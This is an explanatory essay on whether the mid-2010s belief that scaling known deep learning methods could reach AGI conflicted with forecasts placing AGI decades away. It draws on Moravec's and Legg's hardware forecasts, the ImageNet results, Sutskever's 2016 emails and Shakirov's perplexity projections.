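# The scaling hypothesis around 2016 and its tension with long AI timelines

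## What the claim says and why it seems to conflict with long timelines

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that known deep learning methods will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) with enough computing power, data and model size. A few researchers held some form of it in the mid-2010s, years before it had that name. Forecasts from the same period typically put AGI several decades away. The two views seem to conflict because, if the methods already existed, it is hard to see why AGI would take decades. Whether they actually conflict depends on which form of the claim people held, how confident they were, and how much computing power they thought AGI would take.

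### Deep learning, training and AGI

Deep learning produces a computer program from examples instead of hand-written rules. The program is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple units. Each unit combines numbers from the layer before and passes on the result. Every connection between units has a strength, called its weight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a network for images, in which the first layers come to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces and objects. These features emerge as training adjusts the weights, without any programmer specifying them.

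Cold Takes' *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*, a blog post, illustrates training with a much smaller case, linear regression, which means fitting a straight line y = ax + b to data. The line has two adjustable numbers, or parameters, a and b. Its error is the squared gap between the y it predicts and the true y, and a formula gives the best a and b directly. A large neural network has millions or billions of parameters and no such formula, so training searches for good values by gradient descent. For each parameter w, the computer works out how the error L would change if w changed slightly, then moves w a small step (of size η) in the direction that lowers L.

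w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

It repeats this step as it works through the data. The network determines what kind of function the computer fits, and the learning algorithm determines how the computer searches for the weights. People who say that "the methods exist" may mean the network, the learning algorithm, or both.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this whole process, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). The numbers vary so widely that people compare them in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the main stage of training for today's leading models uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The report attributes most of the past decade's advances to larger training runs. Researchers also find methods that reach the same performance with less compute,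 which is called algorithmic progress, and this makes it harder to tell what scale alone achieved.

AGI is a system that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can, but forecasts differ in the exact target they use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and people then checked, sets the bar at doing most economically valuable work at human level or better. The large expert surveys ask instead about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which in the 2023 survey cited by the report means machines that outperform humans at every task. The median date in that survey was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work. Because the date depends so much on the target, a forecast is hard to use unless it states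 its target.

### Four versions of the claim

"Known methods" can mean several things, and most confusion about who believed what in 2016 comes from this ambiguity. The table lists the versions of the claim from strongest to weakest.

| Version | A change it allows | A change it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| **Run it larger.** Existing programs reach AGI with more compute, data and units. | Giving a next-word predictor a hundred times as many units and a hundred times as much text | Replacing its network design with a new one, such as the transformer of 2017 |
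| **Same algorithms.** Existing learning algorithms reach AGI after engineering and tuning. | Moving to the transformer while keeping gradient descent | Dropping gradient descent for a different learning algorithm, even an old one such as evolutionary search |
| **Prosaic AGI.** No qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works is necessary. | Using evolutionary search, or attaching a textbook planning algorithm to the network | A new principle without which the system fails, for instance of how a learner forms a reusable concept from one example |
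| **Deep learning plus breakthroughs.** Large networks supply most of AGI, and a few discoveries supply the rest. | Finding that principle and building it into a large network | An AGI with no deep learning at its core, such as a very large body of hand-written logical rules |

"Prosaic AGI" is a term that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, introduced in November 2016.

The versions nest. If running today's programs larger is enough, then every weaker version is true as well, so a consistent person's probabilities can only stay level or rise on the way down the table:

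P(run it larger) ≤ P(same algorithms) ≤ P(prosaic AGI) ≤ P(deep learning plus breakthroughs)

A researcher might reasonably give the top row 2% and the bottom row 70%, so it would be misleading to quote either number alone as her view of scaling.

The scaling hypothesis usually means the same-algorithms version. Even the "strong" version in the essayist Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* is of this kind. It applies only once somebody has found an architecture that scales, which leaves room for some searching first. His weak version, in which researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece and then scale them up, belongs in the bottom row.

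The transformer seems to count against the strongest version of the claim, that existing methods only need to be run at a larger scale. Most leading models now use the transformer, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits it with significant improvements in translation, language processing, and image and speech recognition. But it may only have made the same results less expensive to reach. Gwern suspects that the older recurrent networks, which read text one step at a time, would probably have worked too. This conjecture is hard to check because, by his own account, those networks were much more expensive to train at large size. A defender of the strongest version can always reply this way, which makes that version difficult to refute and not very informative.

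At the other end, *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* describes what would make all four versions false. The post supposes, for the sake of argument, that human intelligence rests on a learning algorithm fundamentally different from deep neural networks. It excludes smaller differences, such as another network architecture or another regulariser (a device that discourages a network from fitting noise), which are compatible with the same-algorithms version. If AGI requires the brain's algorithm in place of deep learning, no amount of scaling deep learning would produce it, even with a handful of additions.

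### Believing the claim and giving it a probability

Someone who gives the same-algorithms version a 15% chance thinks it is probably false, but may still have good reason to work on it, since a 15% chance of something this important is worth taking seriously. Such a person is easy to mistake for a believer because she writes about the idea, defends it against people who dismiss it, and plans for the world in which it is true. The description "took scaling seriously in 2016" fits her as well as it fits someone who gives the idea a 90% chance, though the two should have very different AI timelines.

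The claim that deep learning would reach AGI with enough scale also differs from the claim that AGI will in fact arrive that way. A person can accept the first and doubt the second because she expects a cleverer method to get there sooner or expects nobody to pay for the scale. The first claim also needs some limit on how much scale counts as "enough". Gwern points out that theorists already have algorithms that solve intelligence in theory but need computers bigger than the universe. A scaling hypothesis with no limit on compute could be true and just as impractical.

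### The apparent contradiction

A timeline, in this literature, is a person's probability distribution over the date at which a stated level of AI arrives. The median timeline is the date by which that person gives a 50% chance of arrival. With those terms the puzzle takes the form of a short argument:

1. The methods needed for AGI already exist.
2. Only scale is missing.
3. So AGI should be near.
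4. Yet the median forecast is decades away.

Anyone who accepts the first two lines and also holds a median decades out seems to have made a mistake somewhere.

"Only scale is missing" does not by itself imply "AGI should be near." That conclusion depends on further premises that people rarely state, including how much scale is missing. The claim is consistent with a shortfall of either two or twelve orders of magnitude.

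Another is how quickly anyone can reach the necessary scale. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, found that training compute doubled roughly every 20 months before 2010 and roughly every 6 months after deep learning took off in the early 2010s. Over ten years, the slower rate multiplies compute by 64 and the faster one by about a million. Forecasters in 2016 didn't have this paper, and two who agreed about everything else could have arrived at very different dates by assuming different growth rates.

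The argument's remaining premise is confidence that the methods already exist. Someone who gives this a 15% chance puts most of her probability on worlds where the methods do not exist yet, and those worlds strongly affect her median timeline.

The argument also needs both beliefs to sit in the same head. A median from a survey of the whole field does not contradict the views of a few researchers who disagreed with the field. The more interesting cases are people, or groups, who seem to have held both. OpenAI is a mild example from a few years later. Gwern described it in 2020 as the laboratory that was betting on the scaling hypothesis. In the same year Hao (2020), in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World*, reported that its employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive, and that half of them bet it was likely within 15 years. That is much sooner than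 mid-century, but it also leaves half the staff of the most scale-minded laboratory unwilling to bet on 15 years. (The vote was partly a social event, and a count of people is not the same thing as one person's median, so it would be unwise to lean on it heavily.)

### Documents of the time and later recollections

The label "scaling hypothesis" became common only after Gwern's essay of May 2020, so a search for the phrase in documents from 2016 will miss most of the relevant material, and readers have to recognise the belief by its content. The terms for discussing dates were more established. In a study of past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) already used "AI timelines" and "HLMI" as standard terms.

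*Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence* (May 2016) is one example of the idea appearing without the name. It discusses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each step. The paper lists a perplexity of 24.2 on a benchmark of a billion words. It treats inconsistent text as a symptom of poor prediction, and so argues that a model with low enough perplexity would likely write coherent stories, show common sense and reason consistently. The argument sets low perplexity as a target without specifying how to reach it, although to a reader in 2026 it sounds very much like the scaling hypothesis. The paper also surveys new approaches, many of which "might revolutionize modern deep learning", without identifying which ones. Its argument is equally compatible with the same-algorithms version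 and with deep learning plus breakthroughs.

In a passage that Gwern quotes, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever looked back on the field's earlier doubts about neural networks and said, "The ideas were all there". What was missing, he said, was a lot of supervised data (examples with the right answers attached), a lot of compute, and the conviction that the combination would work. The passage does not show that he believed in scaling to AGI all along, because he gives no date or probability for the conviction and does not specify whether "work" meant recognising images or reaching general intelligence.

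A document written in 2016 is better evidence of a 2016 belief than an interview given in the 2020s, mainly because its author did not know how things would turn out. Memory tends to drift towards the outcome, so someone who gave an idea a 15% chance may later say "we always thought this would work" without being dishonest. The speaker will probably also use later vocabulary, which makes a vague early hunch sound like a definite thesis. Journalists also seek out people who turned out to be right, and less often interview those who were equally confident about some other approach.

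In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, the machine learning researcher Irpan (2020) reread a forecast he had made in 2015. It had the probability of AGI rising from 10% to 50% in 5 years, then from 50% to 90% in 20. He now thought this was absurdly skewed for an event that might never happen. He also thought the five years since the forecast had surprised him more often than average, in both directions. Unsupervised learning (learning from data without human labels) had improved far faster than he expected, and transfer learning (applying skills from one task to another) more slowly. He widened the span between his 10% and 90% dates from 25 years to 35.

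Recollections have some value as evidence, and they deserve more weight when they count against the speaker. For example, Gwern admits he was highly sceptical of scaling's advocates when he first became interested in AI. Documents can also mislead, because people leave things out of public writing, particularly views that might embarrass them, and web pages change after publication. Gwern's essay is dated 2020 but now includes an editor's note from October 2025 confirming one of its predictions, so readers have to check which sentences are old.

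## Forecasts from hardware and the first large deep learning results, up to 2015

Decades before anyone spoke of a scaling hypothesis, a few researchers tried to work out how much more computing power AI needed. They estimated the computing speed of the human brain, the one clear example of general intelligence, then calculated when a computer of that speed would become affordable. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, repeatedly revised this calculation from the 1970s into the 2000s.

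### Moravec's method

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) began with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it fairly well, and robot vision programs already did a similar job. He estimated that the retina detects edges and motion at a million points ten times a second, and that a vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection.

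100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second

Hans Moravec estimated that matching the retina's processing would take 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, for the whole brain.

Moravec compared this figure with the computing power of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about 1/30 of Moravec's estimate for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. This is weak support for the estimate, because Moravec had no independent way to measure that efficiency, and 1/300 might have sounded just as plausible.

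The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the target, and Moravec expected their successors to pass it within a decade. But he didn't think anyone would tie up a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person, so he estimated when the same power would cost about $1,000. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. AI programs in 1998 had about 500 MIPS, which left a gap of 200,000-fold, or between 17 and 18 doublings. At those three rates, the gap would close in about 2033, 2024 and 2016. Moravec himself expected home computers to reach the target before 2030.

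If computing power doubles every year, a tenfold error in estimating the brain's computing power moves the forecast date for matching it by only a little more than three years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled raising his estimate from 10¹² operations per second in the 1970s to 10¹³ in the 1980s and 10¹⁴ in the 1990s. The date depended more on how much people were willing to pay for a computer. By his figures, a supercomputer owner would have enough power around 2008 and a home user about twenty years later.

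Moravec assumed that software would roughly keep pace with hardware. His evidence included programs that read printed text. At 10 MIPS, good programs relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters, and past 100 MIPS, some learned unusual typefaces from examples. He also blamed AI's slow start on hardware. General computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs still ran at about 1 MIPS, mostly because researchers could not afford better machines. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought that existing computers were sufficient and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins.

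Computer chess gives some support to both men. In a comment on Yudkowsky (2021), *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Paul Christiano compared old and new chess programs. Modern algorithms would have won the 1995 world computer championship with about 50 times less spending on compute, and modern hardware with well over 1,000 times less, so hardware seems to have mattered more by that measure. But he also found that the old algorithms basically could not scale up to the playing strength of 2015, which suggests that better algorithms were needed to reach that level.

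Readers still disagree about what Moravec predicted. Gwern, in the same discussion, reads the 1998 paper as a forecast only of when the hardware would be available, with serious research starting after that. The paper mostly supports this reading. Moravec expected the $1,000 machine before 2030, but he thought computers would need "another half century" to match people's strongest skills, such as movement and social interaction. That puts full human ability near 2048, five decades after the paper, even though Moravec was a leading advocate of the hardware argument.

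His earlier record was poor. In the 1978 article *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he suggested that human equivalence might come "perhaps by the next decade". In 2004 he recalled a more cautious forecast from the late 1970s, that it would take about 20 years and only with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories.

There is also a gap in the method itself. The figure of 10¹⁴ is the cost of running a brain-like program, and training one is a separate expense. Moravec knew this, and imagined factory supercomputers training programs that robots would then copy, but he didn't count the operations that training would take. (Ajeya Cotra's compute model of 2020 made that count its central quantity.)

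### Legg's forecast

By 2009, Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind the following year, had been predicting for about ten years that human-level AGI would arrive in 2025. He explained his reasons in a year-end post, Legg (2009), *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. He plotted the speed of the world's fastest computers over fifty years and extended the line to 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. His 2020 figure was slightly early, as the fastest machine on the TOP500 ranking that year reached about 4 × 10¹⁷ and the first to pass 10¹⁸ on that list appeared in 2022.

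In 2009 Legg concluded that computing power would probably no longer be the obstacle, and that the main question was "whether we can find the right algorithms". Neuroscience made him optimistic that they could be found. Experts told him that they already had a good idea of how the brain does reinforcement learning (learning from reward), and would understand it within ten years. He called the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, the "really tough nut", but guessed that deep belief networks, an early kind of deep neural network, and several related models would produce a good enough substitute within ten years. Because he thought the right algorithms were still to be found, his view fits the report's loosest version of the claim, deep learning plus breakthroughs, better than the same-algorithms version.

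In his post at the end of 2011, which Patel quotes in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg gave his forecast as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode (the single most likely year) of 2025. In a log-normal distribution the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The waiting time itself is always positive and has a long tail of late dates, which pulls the mean beyond the mode. With μ and σ as the mean and standard deviation of that bell curve:

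mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)  median = e^μ  mode = e^(μ − σ²)

Legg did not publish a starting point for the waiting time until AGI. If it starts at the beginning of 2010, the mean is 18 years and the mode is 15, so σ is about 0.35 and the median is about 17 years, or 2027. The shortest interval containing 90% of the probability runs from about 2018 to 2038, close to the range of 2018 to 2036 that he gave in 2009.

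Most of that precision came from confidence about the algorithms, because the hardware trend alone couldn't justify it. In a comment on the 2009 post, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that anyone with 90% confidence in an 18-year window needs to explain why equally able people disagree. He named Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT cognitive scientist, as someone who disagreed very strongly. Legg replied that few people followed neuroscience, AGI and computing trends together, and that the few he had asked roughly agreed with him, though he admitted they were probably a biased sample.

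Legg considered hardware and algorithms together in a London talk that October, which Wood (2009) summarised in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*. Legg imagined research groups developing almost human-level algorithms on desktop machines that do 10¹⁵ operations per second, then getting access to supercomputers a thousand times faster. Machine superintelligence might then arrive suddenly. Scale matters a great deal in this scenario, but only after somebody has found the algorithms.

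Fourteen years later, Legg told Patel that he had formed his view around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. By his account, he expected computing power and data to grow exponentially, which would give researchers a strong incentive to find algorithms that could use them. He also expected that in the 2020s models would train on more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. This reasoning is much closer to the modern scaling hypothesis than the 2009 post, where Legg did not discuss the growth of data and devoted much of the post to neuroscience. He may well have held both sets of reasons all along, but the 2009 post confirms only one of them.

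Legg's dates were early even among enthusiasts. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* covers a poll connected with a 2009 conference on AGI, in which the median participant gave a 50% chance of AI passing a Turing test (imitating a person in conversation) by 2040. Participants moved their dates by only a few years when they imagined $100 billion in funding. People who thought scale was the main thing missing would presumably have moved them further. A strong majority also expected designs that integrate several approaches to contribute more than any narrow technical approach.

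### One learning algorithm for the whole cortex

A hardware forecast is more convincing if the missing software is simple. Some researchers thought it was, because the cortex might use the same learning procedure everywhere. On this view, one patch of cortex handles sight and another handles sound mainly because they receive different inputs. The abstract of *Towards machine intelligence* (2016) describes the theory that the brain starts with a rough architecture and a small library of simple innate circuits, and learns all its significant mental algorithms.

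Moravec's 1998 paper makes a counting argument for the same conclusion. An insect's genome has a few hundred million bits, enough to specify the connections of its hundred thousand neurons. A human has 100 billion neurons but only a few billion bits of genome. He estimated the brain's memory at 100 trillion connections with a byte each, so the genome is more than 100,000 times too small to list their strengths. Most of the detail must come from repeated structure and from learning. The argument doesn't settle how many learning algorithms there are, since a few billion bits could still specify a lot of specialised design.

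Supporters also pointed to experiments in which researchers redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the part of the brain that normally processes sound. That region developed cells that responded to the orientation of lines, much as cells in the visual cortex do.

Jacob Cannell gave the fullest statement of the idea in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, a 2015 essay on the discussion site LessWrong. He set out a rough but complete architecture of the brain as a general learning system, and contrasted it with evolved modularity, the view that evolution built many specialised mental parts. He argued that the two views lead to very different predictions about the likely route to AGI. Engineers may have to reproduce many of these parts if evolution designed hundreds of them, but if it mostly designed one learner, they need only build something comparable and train it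 with enough computing power and experience.

A reader of the essay thought Cannell had not dealt with the evidence for modules. Specialised regions lie in much the same places in different people, and even in different species. Damage to some of them causes specific problems, such as an inability to recognise faces, which patients often never fully overcome. Many newborn mammals can also do complicated things before they have had time to learn them. The consistent layout is the easiest of these to reconcile with a single algorithm, because nerves from the eyes and ears always arrive at the same places. Newborn behaviour is harder to reconcile, and suggests that evolution supplies at least some finished skills.

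The theory supports the scaling hypothesis only if the cortex's one algorithm is not too different from deep learning.

### ImageNet and the results of 2012 to 2015

The case so far rested on comparisons with the brain and trends in the price of computing. Direct evidence came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with a yearly contest. Programs trained on 1.2 million pictures and then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. They were scored mainly on top-5 error, the share of pictures for which the right answer was not among a program's five best guesses. The winners had an error of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a deep neural network, now called AlexNet, and reached 15.3%. The runner-up, which used older methods, had 26.2%.

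| Year | Network | Layers | Parameters | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 8 | 60 million | 15.3% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 22 | 5–7 million | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 152 | 60 million | 3.6% |

(Each error rate is for several networks voting together.) For comparison, one practised human labeller had an error of 5.1%.

AlexNet's basic design dated from the 1980s. Its creators added more data, two gaming graphics cards that ran for five or six days, and newer techniques such as dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to discourage memorisation. In their paper's tests, a single network had an error rate of 18.2%, and averaging seven networks, two of which had also trained on a larger collection of images, lowered it by 2.9 points. Halving the number of filters in most of the image-processing layers raised the error by 1.2 points, as did removing a step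 that normalised the units' outputs. These tests don't show how much the data, hardware and newer techniques each contributed to the 11-point lead over the runner-up, which used a different method.

By 2015 a network's "size" could mean its number of parameters or the amount of arithmetic it did. ResNet had as many parameters as AlexNet but did roughly 16 times as much arithmetic on each picture. Its inventors, Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft, also compared networks of 18 and 34 layers, with and without shortcuts that add a block's input directly to its output. This time they counted only the first guess. Without shortcuts, the deeper network was worse, with 28.5% error against 27.9%. With shortcuts, the shallow network stayed at 27.9% and the deeper one improved to 25.0%. Because the shortcuts achieved almost nothing at the smaller size and extra depth did harm without them,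 the improvement of about three points can't sensibly be divided between size and shortcuts.

Progress in language also came from both scale and technique. In 2014 Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le trained a network to translate English into French, and found that each extra layer cut its perplexity by nearly 10%. Feeding in the English sentences backwards, which required no extra scale, raised the network's score from 25.9 to 30.6 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of similarity to human translations.

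These results showed that an old family of methods could improve very quickly with data, computing power and moderate changes in technique. The tasks were still narrow, and the training mostly used labelled examples. The results' effect on funding may have mattered as much as the error rates. Legg told Patel that ImageNet was very influential in attracting investment. Muehlhauser relayed the AI researcher Stuart Russell's view that once a technology becomes commercially useful, even small improvements are worth large sums, which brings in more investment. Moravec's 1998 forecast had assumed that nobody would buy the largest computers for AI.

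### Why neural networks still seemed far off

By 2015 Moravec's hardware condition had arguably been met, but AGI had not followed. Muehlhauser cited an estimate from that year, based on Moravec's method, that computing power equal to a human brain's could already be rented for about $3 an hour. He put very little weight on such extrapolations, partly because estimates of the brain's speed differed by many orders of magnitude. Most of the AI scientists he had spoken to also expected software to be the bottleneck. He noted that computers had probably matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain for some time, but nobody could build a tiny robot that lived like a bee.

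Some people accepted that neural networks must work in principle, since the brain is one, but still ignored them. In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, a draft recollection written after deep learning had succeeded, Gwern tries to explain why he was one of them. When computers are slow and data is scarce, researchers get better results by building in their own knowledge of the problem. A general method that has to learn everything from data looks worst at this stage, so it attracts little funding and few people improve it. Its advocates can promise that it will win on much larger computers, but they can't demonstrate it, so the promise sounds like wishful thinking.

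Gwern adds that researchers could have produced impressive networks years earlier on existing supercomputers if they had known the right techniques. Finding those techniques took many failed attempts, which nobody would fund on a supercomputer, so progress had to wait until one cheap graphics card was enough for experiments. His example is shortcut connections like ResNet's, which he says researchers had introduced in the 1980s to no effect.

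The explanation is persuasive, but it would have helped little at the time. Supporters of any unsuccessful method can say it only needs a bigger computer, and in 1998 most such claims would have been wrong. Gwern asks which performance graph he should have believed, and cannot remember seeing one for neural networks.

The results after 2012 supplied those graphs, but researchers still disagreed on dates. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence* contrasts three prominent researchers: Andrew Ng was very pessimistic about human-level AI arriving soon, Hinton was more moderate, and Legg was optimistic. Gwern recalls changing his mind gradually over these years. He came to see a "nontrivial possibility" that networks similar to the text predictors of 2016, with further tweaks and reinforcement learning, would keep scaling to human level, though he did not think one of those text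 predictors would become AGI if someone gave it a million graphics cards.

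## What the people nearest to the claim wrote in 2016

Gwern described his change of mind about neural networks after deep learning had succeeded. Four people close to the scaling hypothesis wrote in 2016, without that hindsight. Ilya Sutskever, research director of the new lab OpenAI, emailed one of its funders in February. In May, Vladimir Shakirov of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology and Holden Karnofsky, who led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, each published a forecast. Paul Christiano set out the idea of prosaic AGI on 19 November. Only Shakirov argued that human-level AI would probably arrive within a decade. Karnofsky and Christiano gave scenarios of this kind a probability of at least 10% and decided to work on them anyway.

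### Sutskever's email to Musk

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a group of researchers announced OpenAI in December 2015. Sutskever left Google to join them. He confirmed in court that he had turned down a $6 million salary to do so, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026).

On 19 February 2016, Musk wrote to Sutskever that he was surprised the field was taking so long to "figure out concepts". He wrote that linking a large number of deep networks sounded like the right approach, or at least a key part of it. He guessed that the chance of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" would likely pass 10% in two to three years, but might not pass 50%.

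Sutskever replied later that day that concepts were only one of several unsolved problems. He listed unsupervised learning, transfer learning and lifetime learning, which means continuing to learn over a long period, as people do, and said the field was also doing badly with language. He wrote that OpenAI could not build AI yet because "we lack key ideas", and that computers might also be too slow, "but we can't tell". He thought that powerful ideas came from top people, and that massive computer clusters were well worth getting but mattered less.

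This is the weakest version of the claim, in which deep learning still needs breakthroughs. Sutskever gave no date or probability and did not estimate how many ideas were missing, but he said the open problems might see significant progress in the coming years. He was agnostic about whether computers were fast enough, probably because nobody can judge that without knowing how to write the program. Musk, who was not an AI researcher, sounds more like a believer in scaling than Sutskever does.

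Sutskever had already considered a world in which hardware was the main thing missing. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes an email he sent to Musk, Altman and their colleague Greg Brockman on 2 January 2016. Musk had forwarded them a message from a critic of OpenAI's plan to publish its research. The critic pointed to an essay about a "hard takeoff", in which AI passes rapidly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Sutskever summarised the worry as an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware using open research to build unsafe AI. In that scenario, which he placed in the future, the ideas are public and the ability to use them depends on who has the computing power. He thought OpenAI should become less open as AI got closer.

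OpenAI's early decisions fit the email fairly well. In June 2015 Altman proposed a laboratory to "create the first general AI", starting with 7 to 10 people in a spare building. The Verge's *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial* (2026) lists this exchange among the exhibits in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Two days after Sutskever's email of February 2016, Brockman asked Musk how much to offer new researchers, and Musk told him to go higher. Brockman's message also mentions the large sums Google had offered Sutskever, which is some evidence from the time for the later testimony.

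The founders also sought computing power. In September 2016 Altman sent Musk draft terms under which Microsoft would supply $60 million of computing for $10 million. Robertson (2026), covering the trial, reported that Musk had asked Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, for access to the company's first AI supercomputers, and that the court saw a 2016 email exchange between the two men. These efforts don't show that anyone at OpenAI thought computing power was enough, because researchers who think ideas matter most still want good computers.

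The email became public because of the lawsuit. OpenAI (2024) published it on 13 December in a post arguing that Musk had wanted a for-profit company. The email appears under the claim that OpenAI realised only in early 2017 that AGI would need billions of dollars of computing. An email from 2016 that ranks people above clusters supports this account, so OpenAI had a reason to select it. Even so, the wording dates from 2016, and all the visible redactions are in Musk's message. Sutskever was also writing to a funder who wanted a significant result within six to nine months, so he may have stressed the difficulties to lower expectations.

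The 2026 trial added little about technical beliefs. *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reported Altman's testimony that the founders did not want any one person to control AGI, and that he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google seemed so far ahead. The concern about control implies that the founders thought AGI was possible, but the testimony doesn't show when they expected it or whether they thought known methods would suffice. The jury accepted OpenAI's defence that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), so the verdict did not settle what anyone had believed in 2016.

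By July 2017 Sutskever was giving hardware a much larger role, though he still listed several missing ideas.

### Shakirov's extrapolation from text prediction

Sutskever counted unsupervised learning among the unsolved problems. Three months later, Shakirov (2016) asked in *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* whether the field had powerful unsupervised learning and answered, "Yes, we do." One of his main examples was the language model, which needs no labels because the correct answer is always the next word in the text.

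Researchers score these models by perplexity. If a model gives probability p₁ to the first word that actually comes next, p₂ to the second, and so on for N words, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/32. Their product is 1/512, and the perplexity is the cube root of 512, which is 8. On average, the model did as well as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A model that gave every word in the text a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

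Shakirov took results from two papers of February 2016 that had trained recurrent networks of different sizes, and projected what larger ones would achieve.

| Units in the hidden layer | Perplexity on Wikipedia | Perplexity on a billion-word benchmark | Shakirov's projection for Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 38 | – | – |
| 512 | – | 54 | – |
| 1,024 | 27 | – | – |
| 2,048 | – | 44 | – |
| 4,096 | – | – | under 20 |
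| 8,192 | – | 30 | under 15 |
| Several networks combined | – | 24.2 | well below 10, with 10 billion words of training text |

On Wikipedia, four times as many units multiplied the perplexity by 27/38, or about 0.71. If that trend continued, another fourfold increase would bring it to about 19, and a further doubling to about 16. Shakirov's projected figures are close to this trend but slightly optimistic. Combining networks reduced perplexity by about a fifth on the other benchmark, which would bring 16 down to 13. The rest of the projected improvement would have to come from more training text, and his table has no data on that. The Wikipedia trend also rests on only two points, too few to show whether the rate of improvement changes as networks grow.

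He expected a language model with low enough perplexity to show common sense and write coherently, and thought it quite probable that chatbots would do much of this in 2016.

The inference from low perplexity to common sense is weak because perplexity depends on how predictable the text is as well as on how good the model is. The results he lists include a computer-support chatbot whose perplexity was already below 10, at 8, because helpdesk conversations are repetitive.

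Shakirov also looked for a human benchmark. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had estimated that people's predictions of English leave between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of uncertainty per character. Taking the lower figure before rounding, 0.648, and 5.5 characters per word including the space, Shakirov calculated a human perplexity of 2^(0.648 × 5.5), or about 11.8. He warned that the true human figure might be much higher. The same calculation with Shannon's upper figure gives about 142. A network with a perplexity of 24 was therefore already inside the possible human range, though nobody would have credited it with human common sense. (The texts differed, so the comparison is rough.)

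The text forecast is one of the few statements from 2016 that resembles the run-it-larger version of the claim, because it keeps the same kind of network and adds units and words. But elsewhere Shakirov reviewed networks with separate memories, new training methods, and chips that might make trillions of parameters possible, and he expected some of these to help.

Shakirov also estimated that half a billion dollars would buy 64,000 graphics cards and another half billion would train and hire 2,000 researchers, who would get 32 cards each. Running at a third of their top speed, those cards could have done about as much computation in a month as OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020. The budget he imagined was large enough for such a model, but he divided the cards among researchers running their own experiments.

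To forecast human-level AI in general, he compared modern neural networks with the brain. He estimated that they already worked at about human level on the jobs of 70% of the cortex, mainly vision, speech and learning from reward. Since the cortex has a similar structure throughout, he saw no reason for the other 30% to be much harder. Networks had passed human accuracy on ImageNet less than three years after AlexNet's victory, so he expected a similar gap between a chatbot of 2015 and human-level reasoning, which would have arrived around 2018. It did not. He had assumed that a network that matches people on a benchmark can do everything the corresponding brain region does, but a network can sort photographs into 1,000 categories more accurately than a person without being able to do the visual cortex's other jobs.

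Overall, he forecast human-level AI in 5 to 10 years, between May 2021 and May 2026. The forecast was tentative. He wrote that one side's arguments might outweigh the other's by a margin like 60% to 40%, and that serious uncertainty about the next ten years was enough to answer people who dismissed the dangers of advanced AI as too distant to think about. Because of the forecast, he devoted the last part of the paper to AI safety, where he proposed teaching AI human values from a large collection of ethical problems and listed nine drawbacks of the idea.

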